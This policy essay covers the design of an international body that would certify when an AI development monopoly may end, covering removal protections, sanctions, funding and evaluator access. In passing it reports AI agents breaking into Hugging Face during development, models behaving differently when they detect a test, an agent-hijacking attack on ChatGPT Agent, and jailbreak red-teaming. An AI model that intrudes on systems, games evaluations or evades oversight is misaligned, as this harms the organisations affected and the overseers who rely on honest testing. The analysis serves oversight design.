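If Congress created an American agency to license advanced AI or to order developers to stop, its members would be in much the same position as the FTC's. No history like that of the early national banks would justify an exception for them.

Congress could perhaps stop the president from freely dismissing the members of an agency with weaker powers, such as one that tested AI models and reported its findings to Congress. In *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the power to sue companies from powers to investigate and inform, which may serve only to help Congress legislate. But the protection would look doubtful if a statute automatically lifted the ban once the agency issued a certificate, because the agency would then be changing what companies may legally do. The Court deliberately left the boundary of executive power undefined, so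 no drafter could be sure that courts would uphold the protection.

The Congressional Research Service suggests some alternatives to removal protection that leave the president's power to dismiss members intact, such as a quorum requirement. Suppose an agency had nine seats and could certify only with seven members present. A president who wanted a certificate and fired four opponents would have five members left, and the Senate would have to confirm two replacements before the agency could act. But a president who wanted to prevent a certificate could fire three members and leave their seats empty. Such rules therefore help prevent premature certification but make it easier to delay certification needlessly.

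A treaty body would avoid most of this problem. Its members would hold office under the treaty, so the president could not dismiss them, just as he cannot dismiss a judge of the ICJ. The officials who carried out the body's decisions inside the United States would still answer to him. This is a good reason to have a single international body make the certification decisions, rather than a network of national agencies that each certify for their own country. The treaty would then have to provide the court, the hearing and the interim protection that Cook got from American judges.

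### José Bustani and the OPCW

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had access to a court but not to a hearing or interim protection when the United States, the organisation's largest contributor, wanted to remove him. Member states had unanimously reappointed him for a second term that ran until May 2005. Early in 2002, the United States asked him to resign, accusing him of mismanagement and confrontational behaviour. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, since inspections there would have weakened the case for war.

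The treaty had no procedure for dismissing a director-general. In March, the United States called for a vote of no confidence in Bustani at the OPCW's Executive Council and lost. A decision there needs the support of two-thirds of all 41 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The United States then called a special session of all the member states, where a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. The 48 were 87 per cent of the votes cast, but only about a third of the organisation's roughly 145 members. The United States paid about 22 per cent of the budget, and governments had reason to fear that it would stop paying.

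Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not review a decision by its member states. The tribunal rejected this argument in Judgment No. 2232, of July 2003. It held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that governments would destroy that protection if they could end the term at will. Under the ruling, they could dismiss a director-general for grave misconduct, but only after he had defended himself before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had received no such hearing, and the reasons for his dismissal were vague.

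The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded him his pay for the rest of the term, plus 50,000 euros in moral damages, but it did not reinstate him. Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had been director-general for about a year by then, and the invasion of Iraq had begun four months earlier. The OPCW paid the award, so the governments that had voted unlawfully shared the cost with those that had not. An award of this size would do little to deter a government that expects to gain billions from a change of personnel.

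### The governor of Latvia's central bank

EU law gives the governors of national central banks a stronger remedy. A government may remove a governor only if the governor no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. The governor can challenge the decision directly in the EU Court of Justice, and so can the ECB's Governing Council, which includes the central bank governors of the euro countries.

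In February 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption bureau arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the central bank, on suspicion of taking a bribe. It released him two days later on condition that he stop performing his duties. Latvia argued that the EU court had no jurisdiction because the restriction was a temporary security measure and not a dismissal.

The judges rejected this argument in February 2019, in the joined cases *Rimšēvičs v Latvia* and *ECB v Latvia*, reasoning that a government could otherwise keep a governor out indefinitely through a series of temporary bans. Latvia then had to show sufficient indications of serious misconduct, but the documents it sent contained no evidence for the accusation. The court annulled the suspension without sending the case back to a Latvian court. While the case was pending, an interim order had let Rimšēvičs name a substitute on the Governing Council,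 so Latvia could still be represented there.

Rimšēvičs returned to running the central bank for the last ten months of his term, which ended that December. In 2023, a Latvian court convicted him of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison. He denied the charges and appealed. The conviction does not show that the EU court was wrong, because that court had to rule on the evidence Latvia gave it. Strong protection will sometimes leave someone in office who is later convicted of corruption, and a prosecutor can reduce this risk by giving the reviewing court real evidence.

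All four officials in this table won a ruling, but only two of them kept or regained their posts.

| Official | Dismissal or suspension | Time until the favourable ruling | In office afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Humphrey, FTC | October 1933 | About 20 months | No, he had died |
| José Bustani, OPCW | April 2002 | 15 months | No |
| Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, Bank of Latvia | February 2018 | 12 months | Yes |
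| Lisa Cook, Federal Reserve | August 2025 | 15 days (interim order) | Yes, she never had to leave |

A certifying body that reviewed exclusivity every year would hold at least one review during a 15-month lawsuit. If a certificate needed seven of nine votes, an empty seat would have the same effect as a vote against. A government that wanted exclusivity to continue could therefore benefit from an unlawful dismissal even if it had no influence over who filled the seat.

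### Retaliation that leaves the office untouched

A government can punish members without removing them, even after they have left office. Andreas Georgiou, a former International Monetary Fund economist, took over Greece's statistics office in 2010 and raised the official estimate of the 2009 budget deficit to more than 15 per cent of national income. The EU's statistics office accepted his figures, but Greek prosecutors pursued him for years over claims that he had inflated the deficit and so harmed the country. Courts repeatedly cleared him of the main accusation, but in 2017 one gave him a suspended two-year sentence for publishing the figures without a vote by his board.

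A member who certified, or refused to certify, that ending exclusivity was safe could face a similar case at home under laws on state secrets or economic sabotage. Even if the prosecution never succeeded, years of legal bills and the risk of arrest on every visit home would be a warning to the rest of the board.

Sanctions can reach members who live abroad. In February 2025, President Trump signed an order that allows the United States to freeze the assets of ICC officials and to bar them and their immediate families from the country. The United States is not a member of the court and objects to its investigations of American and Israeli conduct. By the end of 2025, it had sanctioned eight of the court's 18 judges, as well as the prosecutor and his two deputies. (It had also sanctioned an earlier prosecutor in 2020, and President Biden lifted those measures the following year.)

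The American government tied its sanctions on International Criminal Court judges to particular rulings. In June 2025, it sanctioned two judges for authorising an investigation in Afghanistan and two others over the arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In December, it sanctioned two more, three days after they voted with the majority to reject an Israeli appeal.

The effects of sanctions extend beyond American bank accounts. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that a travel site had cancelled his booking for a hotel in France. European banks may also turn away sanctioned customers because they fear losing access to dollars. Members of a certifying body would be especially exposed if they needed American cloud services to test AI models.

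After the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for President Putin in 2023, Russia put the court's prosecutor and several of its judges on wanted lists. In December 2025, a Moscow court sentenced the prosecutor and eight judges to prison in their absence.

None of this has visibly changed the ICC's decisions. The judges who rejected the Israeli appeal in December knew what had happened to their colleagues. But nobody can count the good candidates who have since decided not to stand for election. The same measures might work better against a certifying body, whose members would include scientists with careers, research grants and collaborators in the countries that could punish them.

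### Immunities and other remedies

International officials are normally immune from trial for what they do in their work. A 1946 UN convention gives experts on UN missions immunity from arrest during the mission, and permanent immunity from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say, write or do as part of it.

Members most need this protection against their own governments. In the 1980s, a UN body asked Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, to write a report on human rights and young people. Romania prevented him from travelling to present it and claimed he was too ill to work. Mazilu complained of strong pressure on him and his family. In December 1989, the ICJ advised that the UN's convention on privileges and immunities protects experts even in their own countries. The Romanian dictatorship fell a week later, which probably helped him more than the court's opinion did.

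Immunity may also be recognized too late to spare someone a long lawsuit. Companies in Malaysia sued Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer and the UN's expert on the independence of judges, over remarks about the country's courts in a magazine interview. The UN secretary-general found that he had spoken in his official role, but the Malaysian courts let the first case proceed. In 1999, more than two years after that case began, the International Court of Justice advised that Malaysia should have told its courts about the finding, and that the courts should have decided the question of immunity at the start.

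The certifying body's treaty could require national courts to accept the body's own finding that a member was acting officially, unless an international tribunal overruled it. But immunity should not cover bribery. In a 2021 ruling on Rimšēvičs, requested by Latvian judges, the EU Court of Justice held that central bank governors have immunity for official acts and that taking bribes is not an official act. National prosecutors can proceed if the conduct was clearly not official, but they must ask the ECB to lift the immunity if there is doubt.

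Immunity binds only states that have agreed to it, and it does little against sanctions or visa bans, which a government can impose without taking anyone to court. Laws that forbid companies to obey foreign sanctions offer some help. The EU has had such a law since 1996, but by the end of 2025 it had not extended the law to the sanctions against the ICC, although the European Parliament had asked it to. Even where the law applies, it may not be enough. In a 2021 case about Iran's Bank Melli, the EU court held that a company may have to prove it did not drop a customer to comply with American sanctions, but it also told national courts to consider whether keeping the customer would cause the company disproportionate losses.

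Preparing for sanctions would be easier before anyone imposes them. The host state's central bank could hold members' salary accounts, because a foreign government would probably hesitate longer to threaten a central bank than a commercial one. The body could pay for members' legal defence during and after their terms. It could also avoid relying on a single country's software or cloud services.

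Secret voting would make it harder to single out individual members. The body could publish its reasons and the number of votes on each side without saying how each member voted. But outsiders could no longer see whether a member always voted the way one government wanted.

Members' families are the hardest to protect. The host state could offer partners and children residence, schooling and the right to work. But a member's parents may not want to move, and some governments can refuse to let relatives leave. Candidates from those countries would take a risk that no treaty could remove, and the selection panel should tell them so before they accept.

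### A model removal clause

The following clause assumes nine members, each with a reserve who can take over the seat. The hearing and interim protection come from *Cook*, and direct access to an international court comes from the Latvian case. Governments have no vote on dismissal because of what happened to Bustani.

1. **Grounds.** A member may lose office only for serious misconduct, lasting incapacity or persistent failure to do the work. Serious misconduct includes taking a bribe, hiding a financial interest in an AI developer, falsifying evidence and deliberately leaking secrets. Conduct before appointment counts only if the member concealed it from the selection panel and it would have led to rejection. A vote, an opinion or a government's loss of confidence is never a ground.
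2. **Complaint.** Any member state, board member or employee may submit a complaint with evidence. Three judges, drawn by lot from a standing list, have 14 days to reject it or turn it into a written charge. None of them may come from the accused member's country or from a country that made the complaint.
3. **Answer.** The member receives the charge and the evidence, and has 30 days to reply. If some of the evidence is secret, the member gets a summary, and a lawyer with security clearance sees the rest.
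4. **Interim service.** The member stays in office. The judges may order a suspension only if they find strong evidence of serious misconduct and an immediate danger to secrets, witnesses or the integrity of a vote. A suspension lasts 60 days, and the judges may renew it once. The reserve takes the seat during that time.
5. **Ruling.** The judges rule within 60 days of the reply and publish their reasons, leaving out only what must stay secret. If they find that a ground exists and is serious enough, the member loses office and the reserve serves the rest of the term.
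6. **Appeal.** Five different judges decide any appeal within 60 days, and the member remains in office until then unless a suspension is in force. A member who wins after a suspension returns to the seat at once.
7. **Costs.** A government that knowingly makes a false accusation pays the member's costs and compensation itself.

The four time limits add up to 164 days, or about five and a half months. Judges would have to meet them in only a few cases, which seems realistic for a body of nine people.

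The suspension rule is the one governments would be most likely to abuse. If the body had to postpone its verdict whenever it suspended a member, anyone who wanted exclusivity to last could delay the verdict by accusing a member. Letting the reserve vote removes that advantage. A government might still accuse a member because it preferred the reserve's views, but it would first have to convince three judges that the accusation was probably true.

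A criminal conviction in a national court is not in itself a ground for removal, since some governments control their courts. A prosecutor would have to give the judges the underlying evidence, which Latvia failed to do in 2018. This rule could leave a guilty member in office some months longer, but it stops a government from removing a member by securing a conviction at home.

If a bribe could have decided whether a certificate was granted or refused, the body should vote again with the reserve in the bribed member's seat. For example, if a certificate passed by seven votes to two and one of the seven members turns out to have sold their vote, only six honest votes remain, so the certificate should lapse. This remedy works for a certificate only if exclusivity is still in force when the judges rule. The treaty could therefore require 180 days between a certificate and the end of exclusivity,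 which is long enough to complete a case that starts on the day of the vote. The period would run whether or not anyone alleged bribery, so a false accusation would not prolong the monopoly.

A member who takes a bribe can be prosecuted as well as removed. Once the judges have found that a member took a bribe, they should lift any immunity that still prevents a trial. The treaty should let the host state prosecute if the member's own country refuses, because that country's government may have paid the bribe.

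## Securing money, staff and access to evidence

Members who are safe from dismissal still need money for staff and computers, and they need evidence, most of which the consortium would hold. A treaty can largely guarantee budget autonomy when it sets up the body. Access to evidence is harder to secure because the body will need new evidence from the consortium every year.

### Five ways to fund the body

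| Source of money | Who can cut it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Own income, as at a central bank | Legislators who change the law, or officials who reinterpret it | Months or years |
| Assessed contributions from states | Any state that stops paying | By the next payment date |
| Fees from the consortium | The consortium, by paying late, or the governments that set the fee | Weeks to a year |
| Voluntary gifts | The donor | At once |
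| Endowment | A government that freezes the assets, or a fall in the markets | Days for a freeze |

A central bank earns most of its income as interest on bonds. A certifying body has no such income, so the nearest equivalent would be a fixed share of the consortium's revenue. That would give the body a reason to withhold a certificate, because issuing one would end the consortium's exclusivity, shrink or stop the revenue, and put the body's staff out of work. Funding the body through fees would create the same incentive. The treaty could weaken it by guaranteeing several years of funding after a certificate is issued, during which the body would monitor the first new projects.

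Fees also give a regulator less political independence than they seem to. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress still decides how much the agency may spend each year.

Gifts are the weakest source of money because a donor can stop giving without explanation, and many people rich enough to pay for the body own shares in AI companies.

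International organisations mostly rely on assessed contributions, which states owe under a treaty but can withhold. In 2011, UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, admitted Palestine as a member. American law forbids funding a UN agency that admits Palestine, so the United States immediately stopped paying its 22 per cent share of the budget. It lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference two years later. The UN is just as slow to penalise non-payment, since a state loses its General Assembly vote only when it owes two years' contributions.

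At the end of 2025, states owed the UN's regular budget about $1.6 billion, a record. UN rules make the problem worse by requiring the organisation to credit unspent money back to its members, even when it couldn't spend the money because they paid late. A certifying body should be able to keep its surpluses as a reserve. Within months of stopping its payments, a state should also lose something it values, such as its share of the consortium's discoveries.

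Suppose, for illustration, that the body costs $150 million a year. To fund itself by spending 3 per cent of an endowment each year, it needs an endowment of $5 billion ($150 million ÷ 0.03). If it relies on contributions instead and a state paying 25 per cent withholds its share, it loses $37.5 million a year. A reserve equal to one year's spending would cover that loss for four years, about as long as a presidential term. But if several states that together pay 60 per cent withhold their shares, the body loses $90 million a year and the same reserve lasts only 20 months.

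An endowment stops the paying states from using this threat but has its own risks. If markets fell by 30 per cent, the $5 billion would become $3.5 billion and a 3 per cent payout would yield only $105 million. The body could soften the drop by basing the payout on the fund's average value over several years. It should also hold the money in several countries, since governments can freeze foreign assets, as Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. It should own no shares in AI developers or chip makers, because its verdicts could move their prices.

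Governments may balk at paying $5 billion in advance. A $2 billion endowment would yield $60 million a year, perhaps enough for the members, a core staff and the annual review, and annual contributions could cover the remaining $90 million. A state that paid a quarter of the contributions could then withhold $22.5 million a year, which would hurt the body but not stop it from giving a verdict. Governments should pay into the endowment when they sign, before the body has issued any verdict they might resent.

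### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's budget

Congress let the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, without an annual vote, which made its budget seem one of the safest in American government. Payday lenders argued that this arrangement was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2024 by seven votes to two. However, the bureau still depended on its director to request the money.

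In November 2025, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a legal argument for not requesting its funding. By law, the bureau draws on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) explains that the office read this phrase to mean profits, and the Federal Reserve was making a loss at the time. Russell Vought, the president's budget director and the bureau's acting head, had already stopped requesting money, and the bureau expected to run out around the turn of the year.

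On 30 December, a federal judge ordered the bureau to keep requesting funding. She reasoned that a refusal would in effect abolish an agency that only Congress could abolish, according to Sheppard's *Federal Court Orders CFPB To Continue Requesting Funding Operations Amid Defunding Dispute* (2026). The bureau then requested $145 million for the next quarter, Asianet Newsable's *US CFPB Asks $145M From Fed To Carry Out Its Authorities* reports. A court in California also ruled against Vought in March 2026, in a case that NCRC's *A Win for Consumers* (2026) describes from the plaintiffs' side. In September, a court in Oregon became the third to rule against him and the first to find that he had violated the Constitution. The administration has suspended the policy, but Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* reports that it almost closed the bureau.

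The administration's reading has serious defenders. *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (Kaplinsky, 2026) argues that "combined earnings" must mean profits, and that a bureau short of money should ask Congress for it. Whichever reading is right, the drafters chose a phrase that a hostile official could use to halt the bureau's funding for months.

Legislators and managers could also put pressure on the bureau in other ways. Early in 2025, the administration tried to dismiss most of the staff, but a judge blocked the plan in March. That July, Congress cut the maximum funding the bureau could draw by nearly half. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the judge's order in June 2026, which stopped the administration from firing nearly two-thirds of the workforce. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes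 the result more cautiously, as sending the layoff plan to a lower court for review.

A certifying body should receive its money on a fixed date without anyone having to request it, and the treaty should set an amount that rises with inflation. The treaty should also set a minimum number of technical staff, so that a hostile chair could not get rid of them while the body still had money to pay them.

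### Evidence, computing power and staff

Even with $5 billion in the bank, the body might know only what the consortium chose to show it. Testing finished models would not be enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during development, when nobody outside the company would normally have been monitoring them.

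Outside evaluators rarely see this much. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that these evaluators often have little time and limited access to models and information. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. A treaty that used the same word would be open to the kind of argument that nearly closed the CFPB.

Even evaluators with good access may have more evidence than they can read. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.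 One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

A certifying body would have years of records to examine, and the best tools for reading them would probably be the consortium's own models. The body could test such a tool by hiding 20 known failures among the records. If the tool found only 15, the body should assume that it was missing at least a quarter of the real failures, since these may be harder to spot than planted ones.

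The body would also need its own computers, which a strict ban on AI development might make illegal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes forbidding anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility, and estimates that 16 such chips cost about $500,000. At that price, 1,600 chips would cost $50 million, a third of the body's annual budget in the illustrative example. The treaty should exempt the body and entitle it to part of the consortium's computing capacity, on machines that the body's own staff control. The entitlement should be a fixed share of that capacity, because a fixed number of chips would soon be too few.

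Staff need protection similar to the members'. The body should hire its experts directly, because if governments lent it most of them, they could recall them before an important review. At an average cost of $300,000 each, 200 people would take up $60 million of the $150 million. Developers may pay far more, but the body could offer researchers access to systems that few other people outside the consortium would see. The limits on hiring from developers should cover senior staff as well as members.

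Developers object that outsiders may leak secrets, and the danger is real if the secrets include a model's weights. Evaluators can reduce this danger by limiting access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to a few people. The body also needs to keep its tests secret from the consortium, because a developer that knew the questions could train its models to pass. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy of both sides in AI evaluations, explores cryptography and special hardware as possible solutions.

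### The British and American AI institutes

Britain and the United States already have public bodies that test advanced AI, but neither was designed to withstand political pressure. The British body began in April 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers told it to concentrate on crime and national security and to leave out bias and free speech. It is part of the science ministry and has no statute of its own. It has reported funding of about £66 million a year.

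The American institute has less money and a weaker position. The Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department's standards agency in November 2023, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main point of contact in government. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* still listed formal authorisation by Congress among the things safety advocates might bargain for.

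These changes were lawful, and a new government may well want new priorities. But a minister could make them just by announcing them. If ministers had the same power over a certifying body, they could change what it assesses without having to interfere with its verdict.

Both institutes also rely on developers' goodwill. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. It reports that the American centre found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. The centre's experts at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI had good reason to welcome that discovery. A developer would have less reason to welcome a finding that its next model was unsafe to build, and it could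 respond by giving the institute less time with the model after that.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month at the White House, several developers signed a voluntary accord that included outside assessment.

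Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

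Anthropic's agreement with METR in October is much stronger. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models, as METR's *Featured Research* discloses.

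Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilot projects with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary a good deal. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

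| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Access | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
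| Contact with employees | Much as between colleagues | OpenAI approves whom they speak to | OpenAI approves whom they speak to |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing on internal-only models |

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Whether or not that report is true, a developer should not be able to buy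 its assessor.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, where employees discuss what worries them. OpenAI answers that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to meet other employees.

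Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, but one of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

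It is too early to judge the results. Transluce's team does not start until December. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report, from October and November, but METR was already reviewing such reports before it had employee-level access. *Updates* also lists a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses. Small teams can find important problems if a company gives them access, but the company still decides whether to do so, and it may be less willing the more it has to hide.

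### Minimum access rights

The treaty should turn the best of these voluntary terms into rights and remove the consortium's power to choose its examiners. It should also specify when the consortium must report. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes three triggers for a project run by the US government: a regular date, a set increase in effective computing power (which also counts better algorithms), and the appearance of a listed capability. The size of the set increase determines how often the second trigger applies. If effective computing power grew 64-fold, requiring a report at every doubling would produce six reports, while requiring one at every sixfold increase would produce two.

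A charter should contain at least these rights:

1. The body may test any model at any stage of training, with its safeguards switched off and its written reasoning visible. It may also retrain copies, to find out whether a model is hiding an ability.
2. It may read training records, internal messages about safety, monitoring logs and all test results, including those of abandoned tests.
3. The consortium reports serious incidents within 72 hours and sends its other safety reports to the body and its own managers at the same moment, so that managers cannot soften them first.
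4. The body may interview any employee in private, and employees may approach it without permission. If the consortium dismisses someone who has done so, it must prove that it had another reason.
5. The body chooses its own staff and contractors. The consortium may object to a person only on security grounds, and a judge decides.
6. The body runs its tests on computers it controls and does not have to reveal them in advance. The consortium may not train models on them.
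7. The body decides what to publish. The consortium may ask a judge to keep narrow categories of information secret, such as model weights, but the body may always disclose that something is missing and how much it matters.
8. The body may inspect large data centres outside the consortium at short notice, since it also has to judge what other developers would do once the ban ended.

The treaty must also deal with a consortium that refuses to cooperate. A company that wants a licence has a reason to supply evidence, because the regulator can refuse the licence until it does. But a consortium that profits from exclusivity may want the body to say no. If missing evidence always led to a no, the consortium could prolong its monopoly by withholding or losing evidence.

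A fine would have to cost the consortium more than it gains from delay. For as long as the consortium ignored an order to hand over evidence, the treaty could make it forfeit all its profits to the states that had given up their own AI programmes. In the earlier numerical example, the most influential government earned 15 a year from the monopoly, so under this rule it would earn nothing while the consortium withheld evidence. If the consortium got the money back after complying, it would lose very little by waiting, so the forfeiture should be permanent. Judges should rule on disputed requests within about 30 days. They should also be able to reject excessive requests, since a certifying body that wanted to avoid a decision could keep asking for more evidence.

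## Writing the mandate, the voting rule and the override

Even with all the evidence they need, members must know what question they are answering and how many of them have to agree. Governments will also want a lawful way to overrule the body, and if the treaty doesn't provide one, they will look for another way.

### The goal and the means

*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes goal independence from instrument independence. A central bank with goal independence decides what monetary policy is for, and could choose to give more weight to steady output than to stable prices. A bank with instrument independence chooses how to reach its goals. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because its governor's contract with the government included an inflation target. The US Federal Reserve had a good deal of both, because its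 mandate was vague. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither.

Debelle and Fischer want elected politicians to set the central bank's goal because bringing inflation down reduces output, and officials shielded from voters may accept too large a loss. In the disinflation of the early 1980s, Germany, whose central bank was very independent, lost output worth about 3.6 per cent of GDP for each percentage point by which inflation fell. The United States lost 1.8 per cent. Across industrial countries, recessions tended to reduce output more where the central bank was more independent, although average growth was no lower.

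Governments should set the certifying body's goal, which is the acceptable level of risk, because that is a choice about values. The body should control the means, which are choosing the tests, weighing each result and judging whether the evidence meets the standard. If governments chose the tests, they could get the verdict they wanted by picking ones that the models were sure to pass or fail.

Some evidence suggests that a clear goal helps. In 17 industrial countries, Debelle and Fischer found that inflation was most closely tied to whether the statute named monetary stability as a goal and whether the bank was free from financing the government. Appointment rules made no significant difference. But 17 countries is a very small sample, and once the comparison allowed for the other features, the estimated effect of the statutory goal was hardly bigger than its standard error. The later study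 of 155 countries by Jung and colleagues also suggests that a clear goal helps.

Governments tend to add goals over time. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand recounts that between 1936 and 1964 its objectives grew to cover social welfare, production, trade and employment, before the 1989 Act made price stability the goal. Canada instead renews its inflation target every five years. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2025), the Bank of Canada uses this cycle to study alternatives and has repeatedly found no compelling case for abandoning a target of around 2 per cent. Governments could review the acceptable level of AI risk on a similar timetable and freeze it between reviews, so that nobody could change it in the month before a verdict.

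### Finke's five-year timetable

Very little research covers how a limit on AI should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO's members and China cap the computing power used for training. Such a cap differs from giving one consortium a monopoly, but the parties face a similar decision about when to relax the rules. Finke examined eight earlier agreements on arms and the environment and found that none specified when its purpose would be achieved so that it could end. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave before then.

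Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing the cap on four criteria, listed here from most to least heavily weighted. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real risk, even when interested parties try to manipulate it. Sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves to governments. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can see that it has been met, and precedent is how well similar conditions have worked before.

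| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a state leave | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
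| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

No condition is both highly accurate and easy to verify. Incidents are easy to count, for example, but someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause a few, and a lack of incidents under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them. Everyone can verify that a date has passed, but developers would spend the last months preparing to expand, and lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure.

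Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, has the highest grade for accuracy. One way to judge it is to have a council of experts estimate the probability of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the limits. Finke expects governments to resist this. They might worry more than the council about unemployment, or be more or less cautious in general, and they would see its estimate as a limit on their sovereignty. That objection is much weaker if governments set the acceptable risk and the council only estimates the actual risk.

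The drafters would have to decide whether to limit the total risk of catastrophe or only the risk added by ending exclusivity. Suppose the council puts the chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent if exclusivity ends now and at 2.5 per cent if it continues, since a secret project might succeed anyway. A ceiling of 1 per cent on the total risk would forbid a certificate, perhaps for ever, while a ceiling of 1 percentage point on the added risk would allow one. The added risk is the better measure because it is the part the decision can change. But using it would let an excluded state push for a certificate by running a reckless secret project, which makes the monopoly look less safe. A military rival could try to block a certificate by threatening to bomb new data centres. The mandate should therefore require the body to count outside projects only on evidence it has checked, and to report threats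 of attack separately for governments to deal with.

Experts could also answer narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove that a system obeys its safety rules, whether they can fully explain its outputs, and whether the system resists attempts to extract harmful answers. Finke describes a test of such resistance in which people spent a combined 3,000 hours attacking one system, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the public was allowed to attack the system, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on such a test would have to specify both the pass mark and how hard the attackers must try.

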